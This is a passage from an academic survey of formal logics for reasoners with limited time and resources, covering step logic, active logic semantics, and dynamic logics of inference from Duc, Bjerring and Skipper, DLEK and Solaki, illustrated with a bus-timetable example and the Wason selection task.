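In words, if he didn't believe a moment ago that he had a brother, he has none. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis ran three versions on a computer.

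In the first version, he learns nothing else. At step 2 he believes Now(2) and, by introspection, ¬K(1, B). At step 3 he concludes ¬B.

In the second, he also learns B at step 1. Introspection then gives him no belief that he lacked B, so he never concludes ¬B.

In the third, he learns P at step 1 instead of B, and two lines of reasoning collide:

- At step 2 he derives B from P and P → B. He also believes ¬K(1, B), which is true, since he had not derived B at step 1.
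- At step 3 he still believes B, and derives ¬B from Now(2) and ¬K(1, B).
- At step 4 he records Contra(3, B, ¬B), and still has both beliefs.
- At step 5 inheritance supplies neither B nor ¬B. But he still believed P and P → B at step 4, so modus ponens gives him B again. To derive ¬B again he would have needed ¬K(3, B), and he did believe B at step 3.

The right answer survives because the evidence for ¬B has gone out of date. However, this depends on how one writes the man's belief about brothers. In classical logic it is equivalent to

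∀i [Now(i) → (¬K(i − 1, B) → ¬B)]

With this version, he derives ¬K(1, B) → ¬B at step 3. This conditional no longer mentions the present time, so he keeps it, along with ¬K(1, B). He then derives ¬B again at every step from 4 onwards, even though he keeps recording the contradiction. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis recognise the problem but have no general solution.

Time matters even more when one person reasons about another's reasoning. In the puzzle of the three wise men, a king puts a white spot on each man's forehead and tells them that at least one spot is white. Each man can see only the other two spots. After a while, the wisest announces that his own is white. He reasons that if it were black, each of the others would see one black spot and one white. Either could then infer that his own spot was white, because if it were black too, the third man would see two black spots and speak at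 once. Since nobody has spoken, the wisest man concludes that his own spot must be white. The silence is evidence only if the others have had time to think, and Elgot-Drapkin (1991), in *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem*, argues that earlier formal treatments leave out this condition.

### Containing a contradiction

In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction. From φ one can infer "φ or ψ" for any ψ, and adding ¬φ then gives ψ. In a logic with a final tray, the man in the third version would therefore believe every sentence. SL₇ has no rule that leads from a contradiction to an arbitrary sentence, and the consequences of a mistake spread only one step at a time. The reasoner may therefore have time to correct it, much as a reasoning model can backtrack in its chain of thought.

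This protection depends on which other beliefs the agent has. If the man also believed the tautology B → (¬B → ψ), he would derive ¬B → ψ at step 3 and ψ at step 4, one step before the inheritance rule stops supplying B and ¬B. SL₇ generally leaves tautologies out, and Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis suggest that an agent could also stop using contradictory sentences as premises.

A reasoner can detect a contradiction and still resolve it wrongly. Suppose that at step 4 the passenger reads a notice that the buses are not running on the Sunday timetable, which is ¬q. The passenger still believes q, so they record the contradiction at step 5, and at step 6 neither sentence carries over. But p and p → q are still there, and modus ponens restores q, so the only belief the passenger loses is ¬q, the one they read in the notice. They also still believe r, since nothing contradicted it directly.

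Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis accept that when ordinary premises lead to a contradiction, the agent has to investigate them. They conjecture that there is a powerful and natural class of step logics whose agents always regain consistency after finitely many observations. The passenger regains consistency, but may do so by dropping the true belief. Sometimes the agent should leave a contradiction unresolved, as when a man planning to rescue someone from an oncoming train has no time to find out which of his beliefs is wrong.

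### Short-term memory

*Memory, Reason, and Time* (Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis, 1991) describes an earlier computer program whose active beliefs can be labelled as observed or deduced. When two beliefs conflict, the program can use the labels to prefer the observation, and a passenger with such labels could likewise believe the notice.

The program also applied modus ponens only to sentences in a small short-term memory, and drew other sentences from long-term memory by association. In most of the work the short-term memory held eight sentences, the smallest size that let the program carry out tasks effectively in several domains. Larger sizes brought no improvement.

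SL₇ lacks this limit. Its agent makes every available inference at every step, so the passenger believes r at step 3 whether or not anyone asks about the last bus. The logic describes a delay in reasoning, but it cannot describe a person who accepts the three sentences all evening without combining them. Elgot-Drapkin, Perlis and others later added a limited short-term memory and other features to step logics, and renamed them active logics. The two conditionals can then stay in long-term memory until a question about the bus brings them to mind.

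### A semantics for agents who contradict themselves

The original semantics for step logics gives each step an ordinary model in which all the agent's beliefs at that step are true. No such model exists when the beliefs contradict each other, so the semantics does not cover the agents for whom Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis designed SL₇. *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world* (Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues, 2008) provides a semantics that covers these agents.

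They propose that an agent who has not noticed a contradiction may treat two occurrences of the same sentence as different sentences. Suppose the passenger believes p, p → q and ¬q, and has not yet derived q. We can represent how things seem to the passenger by labelling the two occurrences of q, which gives the consistent set p, p → q¹ and ¬q². An apperception function assigns such labels. There is always an apperception function that makes the agent's beliefs about the world consistent, because every occurrence of every basic sentence can be given its own label.

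If the agent believes both φ and ¬φ, the semantics removes both, whatever their labels. A set of sentences about the world is then a one-step active consequence of the agent's beliefs if it follows classically from what remains, under some labelling that makes the beliefs consistent. An inference rule is sound if its conclusion is a one-step active consequence of its premises. The clock and introspection rules are sound, and so is modus ponens if the agent does not also believe the negation of either premise, but the rule that derives any sentence from a contradiction is unsound.

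An earlier version of this semantics erased the labels after each step, and Johan Hovold showed that arbitrary conclusions could again be derived. From ¬q an agent can classically infer q → x for any sentence x. Once the labels are gone, the agent can set ¬q aside by relabelling it, and derive x from p, p → q and q → x. Anderson and colleagues therefore keep the labels from step to step. But an agent that labels too many occurrences differently can then no longer combine its beliefs. Anderson and colleagues leave open which rules would make a practical agent as powerful as possible without letting it draw unsound conclusions.

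We can learn little from the semantics about how long reasoning takes. Since r follows classically from the passenger's three consistent beliefs, it is a one-step active consequence of them. Anderson and colleagues prove that, for sentences about the world, anything that follows in several steps also follows in one. The passenger needs two inferences only because modus ponens is the sole rule available for reasoning about the buses.

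### Konolige's deduction model

Konolige (1983), in *A Deductive Model of Belief*, also represents beliefs as sentences and lets the modeller choose the agent's inference rules, which may be too weak to derive every logical consequence. The agent believes whatever its rules can derive from its base beliefs, in any number of steps. The passenger therefore believes r immediately if modus ponens is the only rule, and never believes even q if there are no rules. The modeller cannot choose rules that make the passenger believe q now and r only a moment later.

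The model assumes that the agent computes quickly compared with how fast it can act. Konolige suggests that one could limit the resources a derivation uses, but the model does not include such a limit. In their work on active logics, Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues call such agents prescient because, although they may fail to believe some logical consequences, they already have every conclusion they could ever draw from their present beliefs. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) instead model the expansion of beliefs as a finite computation and let the modeller choose the mechanism.

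### Is step logic a special case of algorithmic knowledge?

Halpern and colleagues argue that step logic is a special case of their framework, in which the data grow with each deduction and the algorithm only looks up sentences in the data. In the passenger example, the data at each step would be the beliefs in the table, so Xq becomes true at step 2 and Xr at step 3.

This gives the right beliefs at every step. The sketch only adds sentences, whereas SL₇ also drops some, but letting the data shrink easily fixes this. The translation makes it possible to ask whether the agent's explicit beliefs are correct, because the framework also defines what the agent implicitly knows. The original models for step logic only reflect what the agent believes, whether or not it is true.

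The translation loses the explanation of why the beliefs change. In a step logic, the inference function produces q from p and p → q. In the translation, the algorithm only looks sentences up, and all the deduction happens between one state and the next, where the framework leaves the modeller to decide how the data change. A modeller could put the rules of SL₇ there, but could also let r appear in the passenger's data without q. Algorithmic knowledge was supposed to explain how a sentence becomes explicit, and a lookup algorithm doesn't explain that.

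The agent also no longer needs its own sense of time. The framework numbers the rounds from outside and doesn't require an agent to replace Now(2) with Now(3). Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues make this objection to a later generalisation of active logic, in which reasoning passes through "stages" that can be related in almost any way. They add that such a general framework implies very little about particular inferences without further assumptions. Predicting when the passenger will believe r requires such assumptions, for example the rules of SL₇.

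## Dynamic logics in which inference is an action

In SL₇, the agent draws every inference that the rules allow at each step of the clock. Dynamic logics of reasoning separate inference from the clock by treating each inference as an action that the agent may or may not perform. They describe what she would believe after performing it.

### Duc's axiom

Duc takes the notation from dynamic logic, which computer scientists use to reason about programs. If α is an action, ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after some way of performing α, and [α]φ means that φ is true after every way of performing it. Duc writes his axioms for explicit knowledge, but the idea is the same for explicit belief, B. In place of axiom K he puts

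(Bφ ∧ B(φ → ψ)) → ⟨MP⟩Bψ

where MP is the action of applying modus ponens. Since the passenger believes p and p → q, the axiom gives ⟨MP⟩Bq. It does not give Bq. If the passenger never combines the two sentences, ⟨MP⟩Bq is true all evening and Bq is false all evening, which is the case that SL₇ could not describe.

The angle brackets matter because an agent can often apply the same rule in several ways. Suppose the passenger also believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining they need an umbrella. They might then use modus ponens to conclude that they need an umbrella, without drawing the inference from the timetable. So ⟨MP⟩Bq is true, but [MP]Bq is false.

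A semicolon joins actions into a sequence. In Duc's example, an agent believes the single sentence φ ∧ (φ → ψ). To reach φ ∧ ψ, she has to split the conjunction (CE), apply modus ponens, and put the two halves together (CI):

B(φ ∧ (φ → ψ)) → ⟨CE; MP; CI⟩B(φ ∧ ψ)

For the passenger, the corresponding result is ⟨MP; MP⟩Br. Any proof becomes a sequence of actions in this way, one for each rule or axiom it uses. An axiom counts as a rule without premises, so even a simple tautology becomes an explicit belief only when the agent performs an action.

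A sequence like this works only if the agent still believes the premises when they are needed. The passenger needs q → r for the second application of modus ponens, and would be stuck if they forgot it during the first. Duc therefore adds a persistence axiom, Bφ → [R]Bφ, for each rule R. He restricts it to sentences whose truth the reasoning cannot change. This excludes "I do not believe q", since thinking about the timetable may lead the passenger to believe q. For the same reason, Duc rejects the principle that an agent who lacks a belief can always discover this by introspection. He notes that a dated version would be acceptable, in which the agent knows at time t + 1 that she did not know something at time t, and SL₇ has such a rule.

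### An unspecified course of thought

Duc does not build his formal system from named rules. The same logic has many equivalent sets of axioms and rules, so any choice of basic actions would be arbitrary, and often one only wants to know where the reasoning ends up. He replaces the separate actions with a single one, F, a "course of thought" in which the agent performs one or more basic inferences, without specifying which ones or how many. The modus ponens axiom becomes

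(Bφ ∧ B(φ → ψ)) → ⟨F⟩Bψ

The passenger's route to r then goes as follows:

1. From Bp and B(p → q), the modus ponens axiom gives ⟨F⟩Bq.
2. From B(q → r), persistence gives [F]B(q → r), so the passenger still has this conditional after any course of thought.
3. Together these give ⟨F⟩(Bq ∧ B(q → r)).
4. The modus ponens axiom also applies after that course of thought, which gives ⟨F⟩⟨F⟩Br.
5. One course of thought followed by another is itself a course of thought, so ⟨F⟩Br.

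Duc proves that the agent in this system is not omniscient. She need not believe any tautologies, and one cannot derive Bφ from B(φ ∧ ψ). But she is not ignorant either. If φ is a theorem of propositional logic, then ⟨F⟩Bφ is a theorem of Duc's system, and if φ → ψ is a theorem of propositional logic, then Bφ → ⟨F⟩Bψ is a theorem of Duc's system.

F also leaves out how much work a deduction takes, as the last line of the derivation shows. The system yields ⟨F⟩Bq and ⟨F⟩Br, but neither formula indicates that r takes more work than q. A theorem with a million-line proof has the same form. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, objects that a logic for bounded agents has to represent that some deductions are harder than others. He adds that Duc's axioms give every agent modus ponens and a complete set of classical axioms, so they cannot describe someone who has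 mastered some rules but not others. His own logic returns to named rules and records how much effort each takes. It has no axioms about worlds or sets of sentences that would settle what B means. Duc's system also began as a list of axioms without a semantics, though Rasmussen reports that Natasha Alechina and Thomas Ågotnes later supplied one.

### Counting steps

Bjerring and Skipper keep the number of steps but drop the names of the rules. (Skipper is the same person as Rasmussen.) They write ⟨n⟩φ for "φ is the case after some n steps of reasoning", where n is an upper limit, and interpret this operator using impossible worlds. Any incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences can make up an impossible world.

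Suppose two impossible worlds are doxastically possible for the passenger, where s is the sentence "it will rain tonight":

- World 1 contains p, p → q and q → r.
- World 2 contains p, p → q, q → r and s.

The passenger believes the three sentences that the worlds share. They do not believe s, which is missing from world 1, or q, which is missing from both. To reason for n steps is to replace each impossible world with an expansion of it. The expansion keeps every sentence the world had, and may add only sentences that one can derive from those within n steps. With one step, the passenger can add q to both worlds and so come to believe it. Adding r requires two steps. So ⟨1⟩Bq and ⟨2⟩Br are true, and ⟨1⟩Br is false. (A possible world already contains all its consequences, so reasoning leaves it as it is.)

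The main theorem is that if ψ follows from k premises in n steps, and the agent can reach those premises in m₁, …, mₖ steps respectively, then she can reach ψ in n + m₁ + … + mₖ steps. For example, if she needs one step to reach φ, two to reach φ → ψ, and one to apply modus ponens, she can believe ψ after four. When she already believes all the premises, the theorem reduces to a dynamic counterpart of axiom K: if ψ follows from her beliefs within n steps, then ⟨n⟩Bψ.

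In this way the model allows for agents who are competent but not omniscient. A passenger who can easily manage two steps is competent because ⟨2⟩Br is true, and the collapse argument does not apply to them because Br is false. A larger n describes a more capable agent, and with no limit on n the agent can reach everything an omniscient agent believes.

Bjerring and Skipper use the same idea against Mark Jago, who drew a different lesson from the collapse argument. Jago finds it bizarre that a rational agent should miss a trivial consequence of her beliefs, and proposes that it is never determinate which one she is missing, much as nobody can say which grain of sand turns a collection into a heap. Bjerring and Skipper reply with an agent who believes only p₁ and a chain of conditionals, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on, and who can apply modus ponens just once. The passenger is such an agent if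 n is 1. The passenger's beliefs have only one trivial consequence, q, so it is determinate that q is the one they are missing. Missing it is no sign of incompetence, since they can infer q as soon as it matters.

The reply is persuasive, but it relies on what the passenger can do, not on what she does. With the companion operator [n], the formula [n]Bφ means that the agent believes φ after any n steps of reasoning. This is true exactly when she already believes φ, because she can use her n steps to infer what she already believes. The model therefore never predicts that she will acquire a new belief.

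### Working memory and background knowledge

Neither model distinguishes what the passenger has in mind from what they know but are not thinking about. In *A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents*, Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini (2016) build the Dynamic Logic of Explicit Beliefs and Knowledge (DLEK) around that distinction, which they take from psychological theories of memory. Explicit beliefs are in working memory, where the agent can reason with them. Background knowledge, such as the fact that restaurants have waiters or that smoke means fire, is in long-term memory.

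For a single agent, a DLEK model has a set W of possible worlds, which are the situations the agent considers possible, and a set N, which represents working memory. Write ‖φ‖ for the set of worlds in W where φ is true. Balbiani and colleagues call such a set of worlds a fact, and N is a collection of facts. Then

- Kφ (the agent has background knowledge that φ) is true if and only if ‖φ‖ is the whole of W.
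- Bφ (the agent explicitly believes φ) is true if and only if ‖φ‖ is one of the facts in N.

K is the standard operator for knowledge, so background knowledge is true, closed under logical consequence, and open to introspection. Balbiani and colleagues intend this because they think of long-term memory as a deductively closed store. N need not be closed under anything. It can contain ‖φ‖ and ‖φ → ψ‖ without ‖ψ‖, or it can be empty.

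Four mental operations change N:

- **Perceiving**, +φ, adds ‖φ‖ to N.
- **Forgetting**, −φ, removes ‖φ‖ from N.
- **Conjoining**, ∩(φ, ψ), adds ‖φ ∧ ψ‖ to N if the agent believes both φ and ψ. Otherwise it changes nothing.
- **Inferring**, ⊢(φ, ψ), adds ‖ψ‖ to N if the agent believes φ and has background knowledge that φ → ψ. Otherwise it changes nothing.

So the update rule for inferring is

N becomes N ∪ {‖ψ‖} if Bφ ∧ K(φ → ψ) is true, and stays the same if not.

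The agent supplies φ from working memory and tries to retrieve the conditional from long-term memory. If she succeeds, she starts to believe ψ. The conditional never enters working memory.

If φ and ψ are ordinary sentences, without B or K in them, the following are valid:

1. (Bφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → [⊢(φ, ψ)]Bψ
2. (Bφ ∧ Bψ) → [∩(φ, ψ)]B(φ ∧ ψ)
3. [+φ]Bφ
4. [−φ]¬Bφ
5. (Bφ ∧ B(φ → ψ)) → [∩(φ, φ → ψ)][⊢(φ ∧ ψ, ψ)]Bψ

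The restriction rules out sentences such as "today is a holiday and I don't believe it is". An agent who perceives that this is true comes to believe that today is a holiday, which makes the sentence false.

The last validity is DLEK's version of modus ponens for explicit beliefs, and it takes two operations. The agent first conjoins φ with φ → ψ. The result is true at the same worlds as φ ∧ ψ, so it is the same fact. She then infers ψ from φ ∧ ψ.

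One can also work out in advance what an agent will believe. For ordinary sentences, Balbiani and colleagues' axiom for perceiving comes to

[+φ]Bψ ↔ (Bψ ∨ K(φ ↔ ψ))

After perceiving φ, the agent believes ψ if and only if she believed it before or her background knowledge makes ψ equivalent to φ. This axiom and similar ones for the other operations allow any formula about a sequence of operations to be rewritten as a formula about the agent's present state. Balbiani and colleagues use this to prove their axioms complete, meaning that every valid formula has a proof.

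In their example, two care robots, Anne and Bob, look after a person whose lamp shines red when she needs help and green when she is resting and wants to be left alone. Anne knows the whole code, but Bob knows only what red means. When the lamp turns red, both robots believe that it is red, but neither believes that the person needs help until they perform the inference. When it turns green, the same two operations lead Anne, but not Bob, to believe that the person wants to be left alone. Both robots perform every operation publicly, since the logic doesn't model private thoughts. It also has no operation for moving a belief into long-term memory, though Balbiani and colleagues suggest that one could model this by removing from W the worlds where the belief is false.

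### The passenger in DLEK

The number of operations the passenger needs depends on where they keep the two conditionals. Suppose first that the passenger has lived in the town for years, so p → q and q → r are background knowledge, and has just noticed that today is a holiday. Of the eight possible worlds for p, q and r, the conditionals leave four in W. These are pqr, qr, r and none, each named by the letters that are true there. N contains only ‖p‖, which is {pqr}.

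| Operation | New belief | The fact added to N |
|---|---|---|
| ⊢(p, q) | q | {pqr, qr} |
| ⊢(q, r) | r | {pqr, qr, r} |

The passenger reaches r in two operations, one for each use of modus ponens. But background knowledge is closed under logic, so it also contains p → r, and the single operation ⊢(p, r) gives the same result.

Now suppose that the passenger is a visitor who has just read both conditionals on a sign. They are explicit beliefs and not background knowledge, so all eight worlds are in W, and N contains ‖p‖, ‖p → q‖ and ‖q → r‖. The passenger can no longer retrieve either conditional, and has to conjoin before each inference:

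| Operation | New belief |
|---|---|
| ∩(p, p → q) | p ∧ q |
| ⊢(p ∧ q, q) | q |
| ∩(q, q → r) | q ∧ r |
| ⊢(q ∧ r, r) | r |

That makes four operations. The visitor can reduce this to three by conjoining all three premises before inferring r, but two are not enough.

So the local needs one or two operations and the visitor three or four to reach the same conclusion from the same premises. The difference arises because DLEK's inferring operation takes one premise from working memory and everything else from long-term memory, so a conditional that the passenger is actively thinking about takes more operations to use than one held only in long-term memory. A familiar rule is plausibly easier to use than one just read on a sign, but familiarity does not cause the difference in DLEK.

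### Two hard cases

Because a belief in DLEK is a set of worlds, an agent cannot believe one sentence without believing every other sentence that is true at the same worlds in W. Balbiani and colleagues include this as an axiom:

(Bφ ∧ K(φ ↔ ψ)) → Bψ

Before the local makes any inference, N contains the fact {pqr}, which is ‖p‖. This set is also ‖p ∧ q ∧ r‖, because p ∧ q ∧ r is true only at pqr in W. So as soon as the local notices that today is a holiday, they explicitly believe the conjunction "today is a holiday, the buses run on the Sunday timetable and the last one leaves at nine". They do not yet believe "the last one leaves at nine". Similarly, when the robots see the red lamp, each believes "the lamp is red and the person needs help" without believing "the person needs help".

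The effect is larger for sentences that are background knowledge. Each of them is true throughout W, so they are all the same fact, and so is every tautology. If the local uses the operation ⊢(p, p → q) to bring p → q to mind, they then also explicitly believe q → r, every tautology, and everything else they have ever stored in long-term memory.

Velázquez Quesada (2011), in *Small steps in dynamics of information*, points out that any approach that identifies information with a set of situations treats logically equivalent sentences alike, so "if p then p" conveys as much as a more illuminating tautology. That may be acceptable for implicit belief, since one could say that beliefs are about facts and that different sentences only express them differently. But an explicit belief is one a person can act on, and somebody who has only noticed the date cannot yet act on the time of the last bus.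 Bjerring and Skipper avoid the problem because their impossible worlds are sets of sentences, which can contain p without p ∧ q.

The other difficulty is the shortcut from p to r, which works however many steps a derivation would take. If ψ follows from φ, then φ → ψ is a theorem, so K(φ → ψ) is true and the operation ⊢(φ, ψ) yields ψ in one step. Someone who knows the rules of sudoku and believes the conjunction of a puzzle's clues can therefore get the digit in any empty square with one operation. They even believe the whole solution without any operation, because a proper sudoku has only one solution, which makes the clues and the completed grid equivalent given the rules.

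An agent in DLEK is still not omniscient, because she may never perform the operation. But the number of operations does not measure how hard the reasoning is. The difficult part is finding out that φ implies ψ, and the logic treats that as already done in the agent's background knowledge. This also makes contradictions more dangerous. If the local believes p and then reads a notice that the buses are not on the Sunday timetable (¬q), nothing happens until they conjoin the two beliefs. Background knowledge rules out p ∧ ¬q, so it trivially contains (p ∧ ¬q) → ψ for every ψ, and the local can then come to believe anything with one more inference. In SL₇, by contrast, the consequences of a mistake spread through the rules one step at a time.

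### Rules and attention

An obvious remedy is to let the agent infer only with rules she has. Velázquez-Quesada (2009) had already built such a logic in *Inference and update*, where the agent has a set of sentences and a set of rules. A deduction with the rule {p} ⇒ q adds q only if both p and the rule are in the agent's sets, so a passenger who has {p} ⇒ q and {q} ⇒ r cannot get from p to r in one step. The passenger can, however, combine the two rules into {p} ⇒ r by an operation called Cut. This does not reduce the total work, but the passenger can do it in advance and then needs only one deduction when a holiday comes. Velázquez-Quesada's example is a waiter bringing three different dishes to a table. On the way, the waiter uses Cut twice to build the rule that if one guest has the fish and another the meat, the third must have the vegetarian dish. After asking the guests two questions,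 the waiter needs only one inference to work out who gets the last plate.

In a later paper, *Inference, Promotion, and the Dynamics of Awareness*, Johan van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada study an action that changes what the agent is attending to. They describe the usual closure axiom as having a gap between premises and conclusion, where an action belongs. They fill it with the act of considering a sentence, which adds the sentence to the agent's awareness set, the set of sentences the agent entertains. Awareness logic had lacked an account of how sentences get into that set. Considering something the agent knows implicitly is enough to make it explicit, so the friend's question still gives the passenger the answer with no inference. Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada acknowledge the drawback: a person can ponder a conclusion that follows from premises they are aware of and still fail to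 see that it is true.

The logics therefore agree that inference is an action, but differ about what the action operates on:

| Logic | A belief is | A step is | A rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duc | a sentence the agent holds | one inference, or an unspecified number of them (F) | modus ponens or an axiom of classical logic |
| Bjerring and Skipper | a sentence true at all the agent's worlds, including impossible ones | one application of a rule | a member of a set that the modeller chooses |
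| Balbiani and colleagues (DLEK) | a set of possible worlds in working memory | perceiving, forgetting, conjoining or inferring | any conditional in background knowledge |
| Velázquez-Quesada | a sentence in the agent's information set | one deduction, or one operation that creates a rule | an item in the agent's own set of rules |
| Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada | a sentence the agent implicitly knows and entertains | considering a sentence | not needed |

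## The cost of an inference

Bjerring and Skipper's logic counts every application of a rule as one step, which makes all one-step inferences equally hard. But people find some one-step inferences harder than others. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other. The cards show 3, 8, red and brown. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to test the claim that if a card has an even number on one side, its other side is red.

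The answer is the 8 and the brown card. Choosing the 8 requires modus ponens. The number is even, so the other side should be red. Choosing the brown card requires modus tollens, which derives ¬φ from φ → ψ and ¬ψ. The colour is not red, so the number should not be even. Solaki notes in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents* that people are notoriously bad at this task, and that experiments suggest modus tollens takes more effort than modus ponens.

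The bus passenger can also reason in both directions. They can get from p to r with two uses of modus ponens. If a driver tells them that the last bus does not leave at nine (¬r), they can conclude with two uses of modus tollens that today is not a public holiday (¬p). If we count only steps, the two derivations are equally hard.

Solaki (2021), in *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, adds that it is unclear how to choose the limit n on independent grounds. Nothing in the logic explains why n steps should be within an agent's reach and n + 1 steps too many. A single number also doesn't distinguish between the kinds of resource that inferences use, such as time, working memory and attention. A person can run out of one and still have plenty of another.

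### Solaki's logic

The modeller first chooses the resources, such as time and memory, and a cost function c, which assigns each rule one number per resource. In Solaki's example, c(MT) = (3, 2) means that applying modus tollens uses three units of time and two of memory. The agent's capacity, cp, is a list of the same length. She has enough resources to apply a rule ρ if cp ≥ c(ρ) holds for each resource separately. An agent with a capacity of (10, 1) does not have enough memory to apply modus tollens in this example, and her spare time does not make up for it.

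Solaki adopts the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's idea that a theory of rational but limited agents has to order inferences by difficulty. With more than one resource, the order is only partial. An inference that uses three units of one resource and one of another is neither harder nor easier than an inference that uses one unit of the first and three of the second.

Solaki counts each instance of an inference pattern as a separate rule, because the difficulty of an inference may depend on the particular sentences in it. The passenger therefore uses two rules in inferring q from p and p → q, and then r from q and q → r, although both inferences are uses of modus ponens.

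A model then consists of the following:

- Possible and impossible worlds, as in Bjerring and Skipper's logic, except that an impossible world's list of sentences cannot contain both φ and ¬φ.
- For each world, the worlds that the agent considers possible there.
- For each possible world, the rules available to the agent, which are those she recognises as truth-preserving.
- The agent's capacity, cp.

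Explicit belief is again truth at every world the agent considers possible. (Solaki writes the logic for knowledge, which requires the actual world to be among these, and notes that one can design a version for belief in the same way.)

Applying a rule subtracts its cost from the agent's capacity and replaces each world she considers possible with its expansion:

- A possible world stays as it is.
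- An impossible world that lacks one of the premises also stays as it is.
- An impossible world that contains all the premises gains the conclusion.
- If the conclusion would contradict a sentence on the list outright, the agent discards the world.

The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ means "after applying ρ, φ is true". It is true at a possible world w if and only if

1. the agent can afford the rule, so cp ≥ c(ρ);
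2. the rule is available to her at w; and
3. φ is true at w in the updated model.

Solaki also shows how to replace the impossible worlds with sets of sentences attached to the possible ones, much as in awareness logic, and uses this translation to give a complete set of axioms.

### Alice and the two cards

Solaki's main example is a smaller version of the selection task. Alice has two cards and knows that if a card has an even number on one side, it is red on the other. The first card shows an 8 (even₁) and the second shows brown (¬red₂). Besides the actual world, Alice considers two impossible worlds possible:

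- World 1 contains even₁ → red₁, even₁, even₂ → red₂ and ¬red₂.
- World 2 contains the same four sentences and even₂.

World 2 is inconsistent, but a person has to reason to notice this because no sentence on the list is the negation of another. World 2 represents Alice's not yet having ruled out an even number on the back of the brown card.

Alice first applies modus ponens to the first card. Both impossible worlds contain the premises, so both gain red₁, and she now knows that the first card is red on the other side. She then applies modus tollens to the second card. World 1 gains ¬even₂, but World 2 already contains even₂, so Alice discards it. Only the actual world and the enlarged World 1 remain, and ¬even₂ is true at both, so she knows that the second card has no even number.

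Whether Alice gets this far depends on her capacity. Suppose modus tollens takes (3, 2), as above, modus ponens takes (1, 2), and Alice starts with (3, 4). She can work out either card but not both. After modus ponens she has (2, 2) left, which is too little time for modus tollens, and after modus tollens she has (0, 2) left, which is too little time for modus ponens.

Alice might also fail because modus tollens is not available to her. Many psychologists argue that, unlike modus ponens, it is not one of the basic rules of human reasoning. Solaki therefore introduces a learning operation, which adds a sound rule to the agent's available rules, and a forgetting operation, which removes one. An agent who lacks a rule must learn it before she can apply it, however much time she has.

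### Two passengers with different budgets

The same method can describe two passengers who accept the same three sentences but end up with different beliefs. Let the resources be time and attention, and let each application of modus ponens use (2, 2). A rested passenger starts with a capacity of (5, 4) and a tired one with (5, 3). These numbers are invented. Each passenger considers two worlds possible. One is the actual world, where p, q and r are all true, and the other is an impossible world, which contains only p, p → q and q → r.

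| | Rested passenger's capacity | Tired passenger's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Before any inference | (5, 4) | (5, 3) |
| After inferring q | (3, 2) | (3, 1) |
| After inferring r | (1, 0) | cannot afford the inference |

The rested passenger reaches r and catches the bus. The tired passenger comes to believe that the buses run on the Sunday timetable but stops there despite having enough time, because the second inference needs two units of attention and only one remains. If ρ₁ is the inference to q and ρ₂ the inference to r, then ⟨ρ₁⟩Bq is true of both passengers, and ⟨ρ₁⟩⟨ρ₂⟩Br is true only of the rested one. In Bjerring and Skipper's logic, ⟨2⟩Br is true of both.

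The order of the inferences matters too. Suppose a passenger tries ρ₂ before believing q. The impossible world lacks a premise, so it stays the same, but the update still subtracts the cost. The rested passenger then has (3, 2), which is enough to infer q but not to try ρ₂ again. The tired passenger has (3, 1) and cannot infer anything. This seems realistic, since people waste effort on inferences that produce no conclusion.

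Subtraction suits time better than working memory. Time that a person has used is gone, but working memory limits how much they can hold in mind at once, and some of it becomes free again when they finish an inference. Applying a rule in Solaki's logic never restores capacity, so an agent who makes a long series of easy inferences eventually has no memory left for another.

### Time

Duc's notion of knowing φ within x units of time, written Kˣφ, measures only time. The general axioms do not specify most of the times. For example, if the agent can derive φ within some time and φ → ψ within some time, then she can derive ψ within some time, but the axiom does not determine how long that is.

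Duc takes the numbers from complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size. Suppose the agent's explicit knowledge has total length m and the query has length l. She can check whether the query follows by going through the ways of making its basic sentences true or false, so Duc estimates that she needs at most

t = c · P(m) · 2ˡ

units of time, where P is a polynomial and c depends on how fast she computes. This estimate is too low in general. When the friend asks about r, the query has length 1, but the passenger has to check four cases where r is false, because p and q can each be true or false. The exponent should therefore also count the basic sentences in the premises.

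Such estimates let an agent who has not derived something herself predict when another agent will know it. Lower bounds are also useful, for example to someone who sends an encrypted message and wants to know the least time an eavesdropper would need to read it. Duc also counts looking something up or asking an expert as ways of deriving it, so x measures the time to reach an answer by any reliable method, not only by inference.

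### The size of proofs

Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, criticise Duc for not specifying the functions that give these times. They propose a test for whether a logic of knowledge hides the difficulty of reasoning, and motivate it by comparing tic-tac-toe with chess. In both games, the rules determine which strategies never lose. Many adults know such a strategy for tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows one for chess, because the chess proof is far too large. Logics that only filter out some of the agent's knowledge, for instance with an awareness set, do not explain this difference.

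The test applies to valid formulas stating that the agent knows some sentence F. A logic passes the weak test if F always has a proof whose size is at most some fixed polynomial in the size of the whole formula. It passes the strong test if a fast algorithm can construct the proof from that formula. Artemov and Kuznets use the size of the whole formula, not just F, because it may contain information about the proof. For example, the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem didn't help anyone prove it, but the computer-readable proof of the four-colour theorem contains enough information for a machine to check it.

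In standard epistemic logic, the statement that the agent knows φ is only one symbol longer than φ. To pass the weak test, the logic would need a reasonably short proof for every tautology. That would imply NP = co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Duc's earlier logic fails for the same reason, because ⟨F⟩Bφ, where F is an unspecified course of thought, is hardly longer than φ.

Artemov and Kuznets then build a logic that does pass the weak test, if one measures a proof by the number of lines in it. Write □ₙφ for "the agent can learn φ in n steps", and let n count towards the size of this formula. The agent can learn an axiom in one step. For modus ponens,

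□ₙ(φ → ψ) → (□ₘφ → □ₘ₊ₙ₊₁ψ)

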